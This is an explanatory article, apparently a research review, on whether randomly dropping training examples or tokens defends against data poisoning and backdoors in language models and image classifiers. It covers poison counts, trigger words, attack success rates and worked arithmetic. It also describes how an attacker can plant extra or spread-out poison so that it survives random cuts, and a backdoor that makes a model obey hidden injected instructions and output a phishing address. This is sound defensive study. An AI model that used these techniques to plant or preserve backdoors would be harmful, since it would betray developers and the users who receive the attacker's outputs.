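# Random dropping of training data or tokens as a defence against poisoning: what it removes and what it leaves intact

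## What is dropped, and at what stage?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attackers have since targeted spam filters, image classifiers and language models. Many defences look for the poisoned material and remove it. A cruder option is to remove material at random, in the hope of weakening the attack more than the model. The material removed can be training examples, words within them, or words in the prompts sent to the finished model.

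*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, divides poisoning attacks into those that raise a model's error rate across the board, those that target a few chosen inputs, and backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase, image patch or other pattern. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classes backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, because someone must also present the trigger to the working model. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) points out that this need not be the attacker, since an innocent user may type the trigger by accident if it is a common phrase. Backdoors are the natural test case for random dropping because a trigger is often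 a definite piece of text that a random cut either hits or misses.

### A shop with a poisoned training set

Suppose a shop wants a text model to answer customers' questions. It fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, here 10,000 prompts, each paired with the response the model should learn to give. The shop collected the pairs from customers and contractors, and an attacker slipped in 100 of them. Each of those 100 prompts contains the rare word "quillon", and each of the responses sends the customer to the attacker's website. After training, the model answers ordinary questions well, but it answers any question containing "quillon" with the attacker's link.

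The numbers are invented, but the set-up is plausible. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, observed that organisations build such training sets partly from user-submitted examples, and they assumed an attacker who can place 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool. An attacker can also leave poisoned text on the open web for a crawler to collect, which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) regard as practical in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They say an attacker might poison fine-tuning data by infiltrating outside contractors, but that researchers know less about how feasible this is.

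The shop's poisoned responses are plainly wrong, because a stranger's link doesn't answer a question about delivery times. This is a dirty-label attack, meaning one that gives examples false labels (for a text model, false responses). A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. Wan and colleagues illustrate both with a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, using "James Bond" as the trigger. The dirty-label attacker takes scathing texts that mention James Bond and marks them positive. The clean-label attacker adds favourable texts that mention him, correctly marked, and the model still comes to associate the name with praise. Clean-label poison can get past a human checker and keeps working even if the victim relabels everything, but it generally takes more examples. Raghuram and colleagues usually poisoned 5% of the positive reviews for clean-label attacks, and only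 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative reviews for dirty-label ones.

### Measuring the attack and the damage

The poison count, M, is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate, M/N, is their share of a training set of N examples. The shop has M = 100, N = 10,000 and a poison rate of 1%. Published rates are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. In one experiment by Raghuram and colleagues, the 5% rate is 181 examples, but that is 5% of the positive reviews, not of the whole set. Souly and colleagues also give rates in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Their 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.0035% for one with 600 million, so the same count gave rates that differ by a factor of more than twenty. Whether an attack depends on the count or the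 rate therefore matters a good deal to anyone who plans to shrink the training set.

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For the shop, one would put "quillon" into a few hundred fresh questions and count how many responses carry the link. Even an unpoisoned model can have an ASR above zero. Raghuram and colleagues measured ASR as the share of negative reviews that the model called positive after the trigger phrase was added. A model that they had fine-tuned on unpoisoned film reviews scored 9.87%, presumably through ordinary mistakes, so a defence that brings ASR down to 10% in that setting has done about all it can.

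Clean utility is how well the model performs on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The usual measures are accuracy for a classifier, perplexity for free text (roughly, how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower is better), and pass rate, the share of answers that a judge finds good enough. High clean utility is no evidence that a model is safe. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, planted a backdoor in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by filling in blanked-out tokens over several rounds instead of from left to right. The backdoored model produced the attacker's output on every triggered input. Its pass rate on ordinary questions was 82.03%, against 85.31% for a copy fine-tuned on clean data, so a customer who tried only ordinary questions would have seen little sign of the backdoor.

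A defence should be judged on both attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy on clean inputs, because deleting every prompt entirely would also bring ASR to zero. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 32 defences, adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model gets right. This measure is especially relevant to random dropping, because a model that no longer gives out the attacker's link may still fail to answer the customer's question.

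### Three places to cut

Random dropping discards a share p of the examples or tokens (the drop rate) and keeps a share q = 1 − p (the keep fraction).

The shop can drop whole training examples before it trains. With p = 0.5, it discards 5,000 of its 10,000 pairs at random, including about 50 of the poisoned ones. The remaining poisoned pairs stay exactly as the attacker wrote them, with "quillon" in the prompt and the link in the response. Each still teaches the model to associate the two, though there are fewer different examples that do so.

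The shop can instead keep all the pairs and drop tokens within them. One way is to delete some of the prompt's tokens, or replace them with a blank, before the prompt enters the model. Sometimes this removes "quillon", leaving the attacker's link as the response to a prompt with no trigger. In the shop's dirty-label case, the result is a mislabelled example that pushes the model slightly towards giving out the link even without the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the result would be an ordinary, correct example. Both consequences follow from the definitions, not from experiments. A rare word often breaks into several tokens, so the deletion may also leave part of the trigger in the prompt.

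The second way is to drop tokens from the loss only. The loss is the number that training is meant to lower, and for a text model it adds up how badly the model predicted each token. If the shop leaves a token out of the loss, the model can still use it as context for other tokens but is not trained to predict it. Fine-tuning often counts only the response tokens in the loss. In that case, dropping tokens from the loss leaves the trigger "quillon" in every poisoned prompt and only reduces the training on how to produce the link.

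The last stage at which tokens can be dropped is inference, when the finished model is in use. The model keeps its backdoor, but whoever runs it deletes a share p of the tokens from each incoming prompt before passing on the rest. Deleting "quillon" removes the trigger from that query, but if the word survives, the backdoor can work as before. Either way, the question loses some of its words. Cao and colleagues tested this at drop rates from 5% to 20%. Dropout usually means a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons and leaves the data whole. None of the cuts described here is dropout in that sense, although Cao and colleagues use the word for deleting prompt tokens.

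Training often goes over the data several times, so it also matters whether the training data is cut once or at every pass. A one-off drop is a random cut made before training, so the 5,000 pairs that the shop discards never reach the model. A redrawn drop is a new random cut at every pass. Each pass is just as small, but a pair left out of one may be included in the next, and over enough passes the model is trained on nearly all of them, including the poisoned ones. With token dropping, a redrawn cut leaves "quillon" in a poisoned prompt on some passes and removes it on others. Defences that delete prompt tokens at inference normally make a new random draw for every query.

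### Who can make which cut

A developer who gathers the data and runs the training, like the shop, can make all three cuts. This covers two of the settings that Cinà and colleagues describe, training from scratch and fine-tuning, where the user controls the training but collects data from sources that an attacker may have reached. In fine-tuning, the model that the shop started from may also already carry a backdoor, and no cut to the shop's own 10,000 pairs can remove poison from the data that someone else used to train that model.

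A user who downloads a finished model can only alter prompts or train the model further. Cao and colleagues assume such a user, who adopts a publicly released model after checking only its ordinary output. They consider further training on clean data the "most plausible" defence for someone who knows nothing about the backdoor. The user could drop examples or tokens at random during that training, but would have little reason to, since the clean data contains no poisoned examples to remove.

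Cao and colleagues' attacker is also stronger than the one the shop faces. He runs the training himself and changes the procedure, which is closer to what NIST calls model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model and its parameters. A defence that fails against him might still do better against someone who can only slip examples into a dataset. Cao and colleagues also ran plain data poisoning as a baseline, and it planted weaker backdoors in this kind of model.

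The last setting in the survey by Cinà and colleagues is outsourcing, in which a company supplies a dataset and an untrusted third party does all the training. The company could drop some of its data before handing it over, but this would do little good because the third party could still plant a backdoor. If the company can use the trained model only through an online service, it cannot train the model further and can only drop parts of the prompts.

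### Why drop at random?

Random dropping is attractive because it needs no detector, no clean reference set and no knowledge of the trigger. Most alternatives need at least one of these. Wu and colleagues note that many methods for repairing a backdoored model require a small set of clean examples; several that they tested fine-tune on clean data equal to 5% of the training set. According to NIST, methods that reconstruct the trigger assume that it is at a fixed location in the poisoned examples, and methods that screen the training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a filter for trigger words that works only for text classification, because it relies on labels. It also describes a training method that requires the developer to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wants to produce.

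The shop has none of this information. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) treats that as the normal case and says a defender should not count on having clean data or prior knowledge of the trigger. The same paper reports that detection defences often lose significant performance on clean data.

But random dropping doesn't distinguish poisoned data from clean data, so on average it removes both in equal proportion. It therefore helps only if losing data weakens the poison more than it weakens what the shop wants the model to learn. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that this holds in general. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, the shop may well have 100 genuine pairs about an obscure product whose name is as rare as "quillon",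 and random dropping would treat those pairs the same way as the poisoned ones.

Two stronger methods also start by dropping material at random. One trains many models on random subsets and lets them vote, which can yield a certificate, meaning a proof that a given prediction stays the same as long as the attacker poisoned no more than a stated number of training examples. The other repeatedly deletes random material and compares the results to locate the poison, which the defender can then remove deliberately. Few studies have tested plain random dropping directly, so much of the case for or against it has to come from arithmetic on the poison counts in attack experiments, or from proofs about the voting methods that do not apply to a single model.

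## How much poison is left after a random cut of the training set?

Suppose the shop keeps each of its 10,000 pairs with probability q, independently of the others. If M of the pairs are poisoned, on average qM of those survive. Each poisoned pair adds 1 to the count of survivors with probability q and 0 otherwise, so it contributes a variance of q(1 − q). Because the draws are independent, the variances add up to Mq(1 − q). The standard deviation, roughly how far the count usually is from its average, is √(Mq(1 − q)). With M = 100 and q = 0.5, an average of 50 poisoned pairs survive, with a standard deviation of 5.

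The number of poisoned examples that survive follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a weighted coin. The chance that exactly k survive is C(M, k) × q^k × p^(M − k), where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from M. Setting k = 0 gives p^M, the chance that the cut removes all the poison.

The shop could instead fix the size of the cut and draw exactly n = 5,000 pairs. The number of poisoned pairs that survive then follows a hypergeometric distribution, and the chance of k survivors is C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n). The average is the same, but the variance is multiplied by (N − M)/(N − 1), because every poisoned pair that gets in uses up one of a fixed number of places. At a poison rate of 1%, the shop's standard deviation only falls from 5 to 4.98. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*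 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares both kinds of cut, plus one that can draw the same example twice, as the basis for voting defences. It calculates how large a lead the winning answer needs to withstand a given amount of poison. The three cuts gave nearly the same result for subsets of 1,000 out of 50,000, but not for subsets of 10 out of 13,007.

If an attacker plants 250 poisoned examples and the developer drops half the data at random, an average of 125 survive, with a standard deviation of 8. About 95% of cuts leave between 109 and 141. If the attacker plants 500 and the developer drops 80%, an average of 100 survive, with a standard deviation of 9. A cut to that level could stop some attacks, since Souly and colleagues backdoored their pretrained models with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. If there are only 5 poisoned examples and the developer drops 90% of the data,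 there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none survive, a 33% chance that one does, and an 8% chance that two or more do.

A random cut can remove a handful of poisoned examples entirely, but it only reduces the number in a larger group. The shop would have to drop 99.3% of its data, leaving 69 pairs, to have an even chance of removing all 100 poisoned pairs.

M can be larger than the number of examples the attack depends on. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) examined 500 images that an attacker had altered slightly to push a model trained on them towards misclassifying one chosen target. For a model trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned images were effective, meaning that the attack would succeed with those alone. For an existing model adapted using the poisoned data, about 90% were. If 40 of the 500 images are effective, randomly dropping 90% of the data leaves about 4 of them,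 with a 1.5% chance of leaving none. If all 500 were effective, that chance would be practically zero.

### The poison rate stays the same

The cut removes clean and poisoned examples alike, so the expected poison rate does not change. A cut that keeps n examples leaves nM/N poisoned ones on average, which is still a rate of M/N. The shop's training set goes from 100 poisoned examples in 10,000 to about 50 in 5,000, which is 1% both times. The rate after a single cut typically differs from the average by a relative error of about √((1 − q)/(qM)). For the shop this is 10%, so the rate will usually be between 0.9% and 1.1%.

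When there is very little poison, the rate after a random cut can differ a lot from the average. Five poisoned examples in 10,000 are a rate of 0.05%. If the developer keeps 1,000 examples, probably none of the poisoned ones will remain, but if one does, the rate doubles to 0.1%.

A random cut lowers the number of poisoned examples while keeping the poison rate fixed. Many poisoning experiments instead test dilution, in which clean data is added to a fixed number of poisoned examples, lowering the rate. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), for example, 300 poisoned examples worked as well in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000, while 75 lost some of their effect at 2 million and 3 million. The closest evidence on random cuts therefore comes from experiments that compared datasets of different sizes at the same poison rate.

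Two such comparisons gave opposite results. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe Java functions in words, with 0.01% of the training set poisoned. In a set of 10,000 examples, that is one poisoned function, and the attack success rate was zero. In a set of 200,000, it is 20, and the backdoor worked in two of the three models. A developer who randomly dropped 95% of the larger set would, on average, end up with the equivalent of the smaller one, which had the same poison rate but produced no working backdoor.

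The other comparison comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one model to love an entity, such as Catholicism, had it write short answers to ordinary prompts, and filtered out every answer that referred to the entity. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to name the entity as their favourite. In a test with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples plus 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 plus 6,000. Randomly halving the larger set gives, on average, the composition of the smaller one, so the cut would not have weakened the attack here. This is likely because the attack shifts a general preference instead of tying a response to a rare trigger, so the clean answers directly counteract the poisoned ones and the ratio between them matters most.

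Draganov and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of a random cut, as a baseline for more elaborate filters. They removed 10% of the examples at random and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the rest. Across four target entities, the models still named the target in 33% to 80% of answers, whereas models trained on clean data almost never did. However, the test favoured the attacker because every example in those datasets was poisoned. No random cut could have lowered the poisoned fraction, and this one left 90% of a very large number of poisoned examples.

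To lower the poisoning rate, a developer has to choose what to drop. Image classifiers tend to become confident about poisoned examples early in training, so Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, scored each example by how unsure the model was about it over many passes and kept the examples with the highest scores. When they kept 40% of a training set that was 5% poisoned, almost no poison remained. A random 40% would have been 5% poisoned, like the full set.

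### Redrawing the cut at every pass

If the shop makes a new cut for each of E passes over the data, instead of cutting once, a poisoned pair stays out of training only if every cut drops it, which has probability p^E. For p = 0.5 and E = 10, that is about 0.001. On average, the model will have trained on 50 of the 100 poisoned pairs after the first pass and 75 after the second, and by the tenth it will usually have trained on all of them. Redrawing also makes it much less likely that a handful of poisoned examples will all stay out. With 5 of them and a drop rate of 90%, a single cut has a 59% chance of removing them all, but over ten redrawn passes the chance that all 5 stay out falls to 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

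Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, studied redrawn subsets as a way to train faster, not as a defence. They favoured redrawing because it lets the model see more new examples during training, but this also exposes the model to more of any poisoned examples. In one version of their method, no example is reused until all the others have been used. They point out that X rounds on a fraction r of the data are then equivalent to rX passes over the full set. If the shop used this version for ten rounds, with half its data in each, it would be training for five passes on the full set, including the poison.

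The table gives the expected numbers for the shop. They are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Training run | Different poisoned pairs used | Total uses of a poisoned pair | Chance that a given poisoned pair is never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, 10 passes | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One-off drop of half, 10 passes | 50 | 500 | 50% |
| One-off drop of half, 20 passes | 50 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Redrawn drop of half, 10 passes | 99.9 | 500 | 0.1% |
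| Redrawn drop of half in which every pair gets a turn, 10 passes | 100 | 500 | 0 |

If training goes over the data only once, a one-off drop and a redrawn drop are the same thing.

Extra passes over the data can also undo the benefit of a cut, as the row with 20 passes shows. A developer who keeps half the data may well train for twice as many passes, to give the model the usual amount of training. Okanovic and colleagues note that training on a fraction r of the data for X/r rounds instead of X restores the original number of updates (the small adjustments that training makes to the model). Because the poison rate hasn't changed, this also restores the number of updates made on poison. In the 20-pass row, the model trains on 50 poisoned pairs 20 times each instead of 100 poisoned pairs 10 times each.

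The repeats may make up for the missing examples, but this is less certain. In the experiments on code summarizers, ASR was lower in the first three passes than in passes four to ten. With 5 poisoned functions among 10,000, two of the models averaged an ASR below 0.01% in the first three passes before it rose significantly. This suggests that repeated training on the same few examples can plant a backdoor. But the effect wasn't steady, as ASR for a fixed trigger in the remaining model fell from over 90% at the fourth pass to about 25% at the tenth.

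Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack succeeds only after a model has had a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If they are right, training longer on a reduced set would help the attacker. But their fine-tuning runs made only one pass over the data, so they don't show whether 125 poisoned examples seen twice work as well as 250 seen once.

### An attacker who expects the cut

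An attacker can't know which examples a random cut will remove, so he can't design one to survive it, but he can supply more of them. If he expects the developer to keep a share q of the data, he needs 1/q times as many examples for the same number to survive on average. If he supplies 500 and half the data is cut, an average of 250 survive, with a standard deviation of about 11. Fewer than 250 survive nearly half the time, but if he supplies 540, at least 250 survive in about 96% of cuts.

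Compensating in this way also raises the poison rate. If the shop's attacker adds 200 poisoned pairs to 9,900 clean ones, randomly cutting half the set leaves about 100 poisoned pairs in 5,050, which is the number he originally wanted at almost twice the original rate.

This would fail if poisoned examples only worked as a complete set. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested whether they do, using an attack that alters images of dogs so that the trained model mistakes one particular bird for a dog. In the test, 5,000 poisoned images were crafted together, and 500 of them went into the training data. Those 500 worked better than 500 crafted as a set of that size, which the paper calls surprising. The test covered only one target bird, but it included six repeats of the crafting and 300 models trained on each set. The clean data was not cut, so the experiment shows only that these poisoned images can work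 without the rest of their set.

The attacker is limited by how much poison he can supply before screening detects him. In some settings, supplying it is easy. Half of the code repositories in CodeSearchNet, the dataset used for the code summarizers, contribute at least 20 Java functions each, so an attacker with one such repository can poison 20 examples. To have about 20 left after a random cut of 80%, he would need to poison 100, which takes five repositories of that size or one with 100 functions.

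The developer could respond by dropping whole repositories at random instead of single functions. Suppose all 20 poisoned functions are in one repository and the developer drops half the data. Dropping single functions leaves about 10 of the poisoned ones, and the chance of removing all 20 is about one in a million. Dropping whole repositories still leaves 10 on average, but either all 20 survive or none do, with equal probability. The attacker can bring the chance of losing all 20 back down to about one in a million by spreading them over 20 repositories, if he can get into that many.

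## How few poisoned examples are enough for a backdoor?

Randomly dropping training data lowers the number of poisoned examples but leaves their share of the data about the same. It can therefore weaken a backdoor only if the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and only if the cut brings that number down to a level at which the attack starts to fail.

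Earlier work on poisoning language models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, so a model trained on more text would need proportionally more poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, in what they described as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date.

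### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

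The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after it reads the trigger. Each poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, and they counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. This measures how much the text deteriorates on average, so it is not quite the same as attack success rate (ASR).

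With either 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training for every size of model and dataset. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet 250 poisoned documents were still enough to backdoor it. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, especially with 500 documents, which suggests that the attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents a model had been trained on so far.

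### From 500 documents to 250

Souly and colleagues did not test random dropping, but some pairs of their runs closely match training on a dataset before and after randomly dropping half of it. For example, they trained the 600-million-parameter model on 24 billion tokens with 500 poisoned documents, and also on 12 billion tokens with 250, which is what randomly halving the first dataset would leave on average. The runs with 500 documents in 12 billion tokens and 250 in 6 billion form another such pair, as do the corresponding runs with the 2-billion-parameter model. The attack worked in all of these runs, so a developer who randomly dropped half of a dataset containing 500 poisoned documents would very likely still get a backdoored model.

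The developer would have to get the number of poisoned examples well below 250, and these experiments don't show how far below, because there were no runs between 100 and 250. To leave an average of 100 poisoned examples, the developer would have to drop 60% of the data if the attacker planted 250, 80% if he planted 500, and 98% if he planted 5,000. For the largest model, a 98% cut would leave 5.2 billion tokens, fewer than the smallest model had in any run.

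The result is usually bad news for defenders, since it means that an attacker doesn't need more poison as datasets grow. But it is partly good news for random dropping, which lowers the number of poisoned documents while leaving their rate roughly unchanged. Because the number matters and not just the rate, a large enough cut should eventually stop the attack. The developer doesn't know how many poisoned documents there are, though, and so can't tell how much to drop.

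### Other backdoors, other numbers

The figure of 250 comes from experiments with one backdoor and one way of training. Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save compute, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, from the halfway point with poisoned text mixed in. Each poisoned text contained the trigger at a random position, followed by 300 tokens' worth of text translated into German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned texts had similar ASRs, even though those with lower poison rates had also trained on much more clean text.

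The one exception involved batches, the groups of examples a model processes between updates. When a large share of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned texts in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues think this matters little for realistic attacks, in which poison is spread thinly. It doesn't make random dropping a better defence either, because dropping examples at random leaves the average share of poison in each batch unchanged.

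In a related test, the researchers took three versions of the same model, from early, midway and near the end of its original training, and trained them on entirely poisoned batches. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last version had read about four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches of 1,024 texts contain about 4,100 poisoned texts, far more than 250. Packing the poison into whole batches probably explains some of the difference, and the low learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, may also contribute.

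Fine-tuning took far fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after them. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. Again, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

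They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

ASR = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^M)

Here N is the size of the training set and M is the number of poisoned examples. As M grows, 0.86^M quickly approaches zero, so N stops affecting ASR, which levels off at 86%. For an ASR of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so a hundred times as much data requires only about three more.

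We can use the formula to estimate what a random cut would do for the shop if its attacker's backdoor behaved like this one. The table applies the formula to the average number of poisoned pairs left after each cut. The results are calculated from a different attack, not measured.

| Share of the 10,000 pairs kept | ASR if 100 were poisoned | ASR if 500 were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% (100 left) | 86% (500 left) |
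| 50% | 86% (50 left) | 86% (250 left) |
| 20% | 59% (20 left) | 86% (100 left) |
| 10% | 19% (10 left) | 86% (50 left) |

Dropping half the data does not reduce the ASR with either 100 or 500 poisoned pairs. Dropping 80% or 90% reduces it with 100 pairs, but even a 90% cut has no visible effect with 500. Chance also matters near the threshold. When the shop keeps 20% of its data, usually between 12 and 28 of the 100 poisoned pairs survive, which by the formula gives ASRs from about 25% to 77%.

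The formula gives only approximate percentages. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. One of their models, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, gave harmful answers to 96% of triggered requests, which is more than the formula allows. A similar formula for GPT-3.5-turbo fits that model's results less well. In those experiments, which used the language-switching backdoor, ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The published formula gives between 32 and 37, perhaps because its exponent was rounded.

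The number also depends on settings the developer controls, such as the learning rate. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough to push GPT-3.5-turbo past 80% at the highest learning rate, but it took 90 at the lowest. A developer who cuts the data and then raises the learning rate to compensate could therefore lose some of the benefit.

### When clean data dilutes the poison

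The amount of clean data sometimes matters. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) is an early example, using models that learn to match images with captions. The attacker stamps a small patch on some images and pairs them with captions for a chosen class, so that the model will later assign any image with the patch to that class. With 300 poisoned examples among 3 million, the attack success rate was about 50%.

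Measuring ASR reliably took 32 trained models for each setting, so the paper studied the effect of dataset size with a score that needed less computation. The score measures how much more similar two images are to the model when both carry the patch. In a comparison of model sizes, the largest model scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The comparison of 300 and 75 poisoned examples in the previous section used this score. With 75 poisoned examples, the score was still high in a dataset of 1 million but fell to about 2.5 in the full 3 million.

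If a developer starts with 300 poisoned examples among 3 million and randomly keeps a quarter, about 75 remain among 750,000, and the attack still worked well with 75 poisoned examples in a dataset of that size. Removing only 225 poisoned examples would leave 75 among nearly 3 million, and the attack would be noticeably weaker. The random cut helps less because it also removes clean data that was diluting the poison.

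The placement of the patch also mattered. The 75 examples that scored 2.5 all had the patch in the same corner. When its position was random in each image, 75 examples scored close to zero. But with more than about 300 examples, random placement was much more effective than a fixed corner. On these results, an attacker who expects to lose most of the poisoned examples would do better with a fixed patch.

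An attacker who only wants the model to misclassify one particular image needs even less poison. This is a targeted attack rather than a backdoor, because it involves no trigger. In the same paper's experiments, three poisoned examples among 3 million were enough to succeed 40% of the time. With so few poisoned examples, random dropping has a real chance of removing them all. Dropping half the data would have a 12.5% chance of doing so, and dropping 90% would have a 73% chance.

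Souly and colleagues also found conditions in which clean data mattered. They usually spread the poison evenly through training, but in some fine-tuning runs they put all of it at the beginning. Training on about 100,000 further clean examples then reduced ASR to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. In other runs they put the poison at the end, and planting the backdoor took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. They have no good explanation for this. In both cases clean data hindered the attack, and a random cut would remove some of that data.

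In the Pythia experiments, clean pretraining after the poison lowered ASR only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been arranged. Later training that directly contradicted the backdoor did much more. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, 50 to 100 examples were enough to reduce ASR substantially. The poison counts above therefore measure what it takes to plant a backdoor, without showing whether it would survive everything the developer does afterwards.

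### Attacks that need more poison

Many other papers report how the attack success rate changes with the poison rate. Most of them keep the dataset size fixed, so the number of poisoned examples falls along with the poison rate. These experiments show how much poison an attack needs, but not whether its success depends on the number of poisoned examples or the poison rate.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, planted a backdoor that makes a model obey any hidden instruction with the trigger on both sides of it. They fine-tuned on 100,000 examples and then tested whether the model would follow a hidden instruction to output a phishing address. When 2% of the examples were poisoned, the attack on Qwen2-7B, an open language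 model, worked every time. Reducing the share to 0.5% made no significant difference, but at 0.1% the success rate fell to about 70%.

Those rates correspond to 2,000, 500 and 100 poisoned examples. If a developer randomly kept a fifth of the dataset with 500, about 100 poisoned examples would remain among 20,000, which is still a rate of 0.5%. ASR should then be about 70% if the count determines it, or close to 100% if the rate does. The experiment is compatible with both. Souly and colleagues' results favour the count, but their fine-tuned models only had to learn one fixed response to the trigger, such as answering in German or dropping a refusal. In this experiment, the model has to learn to find an instruction in a longer text and carry it out in place of the user's, which might explain why 100 examples were not quite enough.

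Clean-label attacks often need more poison too. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, explain that a correctly labelled text already fits its label, so the model is less likely to connect the label with the trigger. In one of their attacks, the attacker rewrites texts in a Biblical style, which serves as the trigger. On a hate-speech dataset of 7,703 texts, ASR rose from zero at a poison rate of 0.5% (about 39 texts) to 60% at 10% (about 770). On a dataset of 22,500 film reviews, it was already close to 100% at 1% to 2% (225 to 450 reviews).

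The two datasets differ in many ways (the reviews are more than ten times as long, for example), so it isn't surprising that they have no common threshold. The hate-speech attack looks like a better candidate for random dropping, because ASR is still rising at several hundred poisoned texts. An 80% cut would reduce 770 poisoned texts to about 154. Kirci and Gursoy measured an ASR of 21% with 154 poisoned texts in the full dataset, a rate of 2%. The cut might therefore lower ASR from 60% to about 21%, but only if ASR depends on the number of poisoned texts rather than the poisoning rate. The rate would still be 10% after the cut, and the model would have only about 1,540 texts to learn from.

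The most detailed figures come from image classification. In *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) poisoned between 27 and 432 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. The table gives their results for two dirty-label attacks that aim to make the model assign every image containing the trigger to a single class. The trigger is a small patch in one attack and a faint pattern blended across the whole image in the other. For these runs, the attacker chose the images to poison at random.

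| Poisoned images | Poison rate | ASR, patch | ASR, faint pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.054% | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| 54 | 0.108% | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| 108 | 0.216% | 62.6% | 50.7% |
| 216 | 0.432% | 81.7% | 75.7% |
| 432 | 0.864% | 89.2% | 89.5% |

Each row has half as much poison as the one below it. For the patch, going from 432 images to 216 lowers the attack's success rate by less than 8 percentage points, while going from 108 to 54 lowers it by 61 and nearly ends the attack. Success with the faint pattern declines more gradually. The effect of halving the poison depends heavily on the initial amount and the trigger. These figures also come from a dataset of fixed size, so they show the effect of removing poison while keeping the clean images. Randomly dropping half the data would halve the clean images as well.

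A more complicated backdoor again required more poisoned examples. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of the patch attack in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so the model has to learn ten different wrong answers. At a poison rate of 0.216%, this version had an attack success rate below 1%, compared with 63% for the simple version. Its success rate rose to 40% at a poison rate of 0.432% and 76% at 0.864%.

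### The same number of examples can differ in strength

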